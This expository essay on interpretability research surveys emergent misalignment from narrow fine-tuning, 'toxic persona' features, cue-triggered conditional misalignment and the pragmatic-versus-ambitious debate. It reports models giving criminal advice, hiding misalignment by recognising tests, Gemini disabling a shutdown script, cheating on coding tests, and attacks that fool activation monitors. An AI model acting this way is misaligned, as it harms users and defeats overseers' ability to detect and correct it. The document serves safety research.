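For the multiple-choice question, the attention heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Weakening that feature on 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's choice.

In this version, heads still divide a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so a high score for "Sally" matters only if other tokens score lower, and researchers have to look by hand for why they do. Kamath and colleagues also went back to sparse autoencoders, because tracing heads between transcoder features involves too many paths. As a result, the arrows through the neuron layers are no longer exact sums and may hold only for that prompt.

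More recently, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into a few interpretable components and found that an attention head gives a high score when query and key features align in one of them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that also take in images, but it still holds attention fixed and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

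*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a paper from December 2025, instead changes the model itself by training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads use far fewer connections between tokens. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the influence that passes through attention required 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answers by different steps.

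## A "misaligned persona" feature: one cause named, most steps missing

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. It is harder to explain why a small amount of training changed a model's answers on many unrelated subjects, as researchers found in 2025. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice to people who had not mentioned code. About 20 percent of its answers to eight questions unrelated to programming were harmful, while the original model gave almost no harmful answers.

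Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Roughly, "misaligned" here means that a model shows ill will towards people or encourages illegal or unethical acts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their comparisons, which helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So neither training on code nor the security holes alone seemed to be the cause.

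### The feature that OpenAI found

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. One model, fine-tuned only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

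To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its activations before and after fine-tuning:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million items on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
- They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, and ranked the items by how much their average activation had risen.
- They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
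- They looked at the texts that activated these ten most, in order to name them.

The feature with the tenth-largest rise had the strongest effect. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to make a chatbot drop its rules by playing a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

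A little more training seemed to reverse the misalignment. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1 percent of the insecure-code model's answers were still misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned.

### Other models and other features

The result holds up well in other models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, independently found similar features in Llama and Qwen. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, then repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent, while good advice produced at most 0.4 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding a single "harmful jailbreak persona"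 feature to a well-behaved model produced a misalignment rate of 62 percent, well above the rate from fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had risen most. The best misalignment rate for a random feature was 0.2 percent or less on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for features chosen by their labels. Half-random dictionaries made this control necessary, and the persona features pass it. But only about 20 percent of the features chosen by label caused any misalignment, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict how well it steered.

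That last finding is a problem for OpenAI's original method, which looked only at features that had risen a lot. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that such a search can miss the most important causes. Their replacement estimates a feature's contribution to a bad answer by multiplying how far the feature is above its average by how much each unit raises the answer's log-probability. Suppose one feature is 10 units above average and each unit adds 0.01, while another is 3 units above average and each unit adds 0.2. The first contributes 0.1 and the second 0.6, even though the first is further above its average.

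With this method, the top feature was "provocative", which responds to heated political argument. It raised misalignment by 53 percent, more than any other feature tested, and was also the strongest at making a model agree with users' beliefs when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features become less active after bad-advice training, and that these features help cause good behaviour. So "the toxic persona feature" names one cause among several, and which one a researcher finds depends partly on how they search.

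### What steering shows

The persona account could answer three questions: whether the feature helps cause the harmful answers, how bad examples strengthen it, and how it leads a model to a particular answer. Steering is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so it mainly tests whether the feature is a cause.

Even here, the evidence doesn't show how much of the misalignment comes from the feature's rise during fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature's typical strength from 1 to 3, and a researcher gets harmful answers by raising it to 12. This shows that the feature can cause such answers, but not that a rise to 3 does. A better test would set the feature back to 1 in the fine-tuned model and change nothing else. If the misalignment rate then fell from 30 to 12 percent, the feature's rise would account for 18 of the 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues instead increased the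 strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent, so their increase may not match the one from fine-tuning.

Subtracting a feature can also give misleading results. In two of Vetter and colleagues' models, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added did not remove it across subjects. Those features can produce bad behaviour, but the fine-tuned models may have produced theirs in some other way.

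In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ran a test closer to the ideal one, using attention heads instead of features. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each version, they found a misalignment direction, the average difference between activations on bad and good answers. They then copied one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original to see which heads moved the activations in that direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions.

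Finally, they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what those heads produce in the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement values come from the original model, so this test doesn't push anything to an unnatural strength. The test is small, with nine prompts and 144 answers per condition, and much of the medical model's misalignment remained. But it identifies a few of the parts that feed the direction, which were missing from the persona account.

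### How bad examples strengthen the feature

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a nasty character because strengthening it makes those answers more probable. The model then shows that character's other habits too.

This could happen quickly. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent "careful assistant" and 1 percent "villain", and that the assistant writes insecure code with probability 0.01 and the villain with probability 0.5. After one insecure example, the odds of assistant to villain are 0.99 × 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.5, which makes the villain 34 percent likely. After a second, the villain is 96 percent likely.

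This is a how-possibly model, since fine-tuning doesn't literally weigh up characters. The arithmetic would also work for a "careless programmer" who writes bad code but is otherwise pleasant, so the hypothesis doesn't yet explain why the model becomes a villain instead.

To find where the misaligned persona came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcasm. Fine-tuning a model on such pages raised the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, they tested whether the pages also caused misalignment. When they tidied the human-written text into answers, the misalignment rate peaked at 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate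 reached 10.4 percent with far less incoherence.

So strengthening a feature somewhat may not be enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that chat examples do this better than web pages. They can't yet tell whether the chat format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the training examples drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. That figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harm, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best layer for each model.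 But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predict alignment scores after it.

Li and colleagues then compared these models with ones they had simply told to be evil, in which the correlation between harm and distance averaged close to zero. But the four models' correlations varied widely, at −0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and +0.69, and the −0.66 is as strong as the same model's correlation after fine-tuning.

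Their better evidence comes from removing directions. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code version of the same model raised it to 15.3 percent. If the two models shared a single direction for evil, removing it should have lowered the rate both times. This shows that Wang and colleagues' result may not carry over to other models. It doesn't directly contradict that result, since their feature worked across code and advice in GPT-4o and they found it by another method.

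Both sides could be partly right if the model takes on a bad character only when a prompt resembles its training. To learn how training strengthens the feature, researchers would need to track it across saved copies of the model, as they did with modular addition, and check whether it strengthens before the behaviour changes. They could also block the feature during fine-tuning. If the model still learned to write insecure code but behaved well on other subjects, the spread of bad behaviour must depend on the feature. To give the steps, researchers would then have to explain which examples change which weights, and why those changes strengthen this feature more than a narrower one.

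### From the feature to "rob a bank"

Even a complete history of the feature would not explain why the model told someone to rob a bank, because the feature is active across long stretches of text and the answer depends on the question. Something in the later layers has to combine a nasty character with a request for money, and "persona" is a filler term for that step.

A single feature also doesn't explain which kinds of harm the models produce. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature.

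In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same variety on a larger scale. They scored eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. Explaining the overall rate might therefore do little to explain why one model lies and another insults people. Domingues and colleagues add that the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test them against each other.

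Explaining the bank answer would require tracing that prompt from the feature to the words, including attention. Changing an intermediate step would test the trace. If the trace is right, replacing the part that represents money with one that represents boredom should lead the model to suggest a harmful way to relieve boredom.

### Matching the account to the job

A company that wants to *detect* bad fine-tuning may need none of these steps. Like a barometer, the toxic persona feature could give useful warning even if it turned out to be only a summary. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its activation rose when just 5 percent of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

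The detector needs to work on models that nobody has diagnosed yet. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively easy, because they knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after one short period of training.

Someone who wants to *correct* the model needs a part they can change and a way to check for side effects. Vetter and colleagues report that, in Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role cut the medical model's misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. Correction may not require a named part, since fine-tuning on secure code seemed to work without one.

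That apparent repair shows why *assurance* about new situations is harder. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the original training, such as an instruction to answer as a Python string. Mixing good and bad data gave the same pattern. When 20 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was below 0.4 percent on the plain questions and 22.3 percent with the coding instruction. The teaching examples that had looked harmless in 2025 also caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts resembled them.

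The speed of the repair is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that near-instant re-alignment in its own experiments was largely an effect of the length of the training answers. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

A developer who knew only that the feature was low on ordinary prompts would have declared these models safe. To predict the Python failure, they would have needed to know what turns the feature on. More testing could also have revealed the failure, but only if someone had thought to try that format. An account of the steps can suggest which untried situations are dangerous.

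### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025 researchers disagreed openly about how much of this detail to pursue. Neel Nanda, who had led the first work on the modular-addition network, announced with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task as a proxy for it, and try the simplest methods first.

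The main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its misalignment rate had dropped to zero on existing tests, partly because the model had become better at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. However, the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, so the rate in real use may differ from 8 percent.

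In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Nanda's group read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never examined its activations. They also regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing what better scores would be useful for. On the evaluation-awareness problem, autoencoder features did no better than simple steering.

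Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different. The Python-string failures illustrate his point well.

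Gao thinks progress is measurable. At 64 channels per attention head, the 2022 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has more than 1,600 channels. His team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with few connections, so it doesn't show that the same is possible for an existing model. Gao also says every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. He sees this as room for improvement, though a sceptic could see it as a reason to work on something else.

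One reply to Gao's post is that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a single answer about the model requires showing that nothing elsewhere in it overturns that answer. This is a strong objection to a guarantee but a weaker one to partial understanding, which physiologists made good use of for decades. From the other side, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers judge every method against outside tests that are easy to run, only work that beats those tests will survive, whether or not it produced any understanding. Nanda's group accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

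Another argument is that causal-mechanistic accounts may not suit safety work, because networks can do the same thing in many ways. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues built attacks that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitors. The monitors caught almost none of it, and retraining them on earlier attacks didn't stop new ones. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a layer from a language model, later layers often compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. If harmful behavior has no fixed location in a network, knowing one mechanism behind it may not help much.

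This argument counts most clearly against monitors, because they look for a signal, and an attacker can hide a signal without changing the behaviour. Some of Gao's supporters reply that knowing the steps should make hiding harder, because the attacker would have to disguise every route to the harmful output. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for a large model. Another commenter fears that a capable model could encrypt its thoughts.

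Backup routes are a less serious problem for mechanistic accounts, since researchers discovered them by intervening and can include them, as they did with GPT-2's backup heads. Blocking one route, though, doesn't show that the model can't produce the behavior. An engineer who removes the toxic persona feature and sees better answers has made a useful repair, but still has to find out whether the provocative persona feature can take its place.
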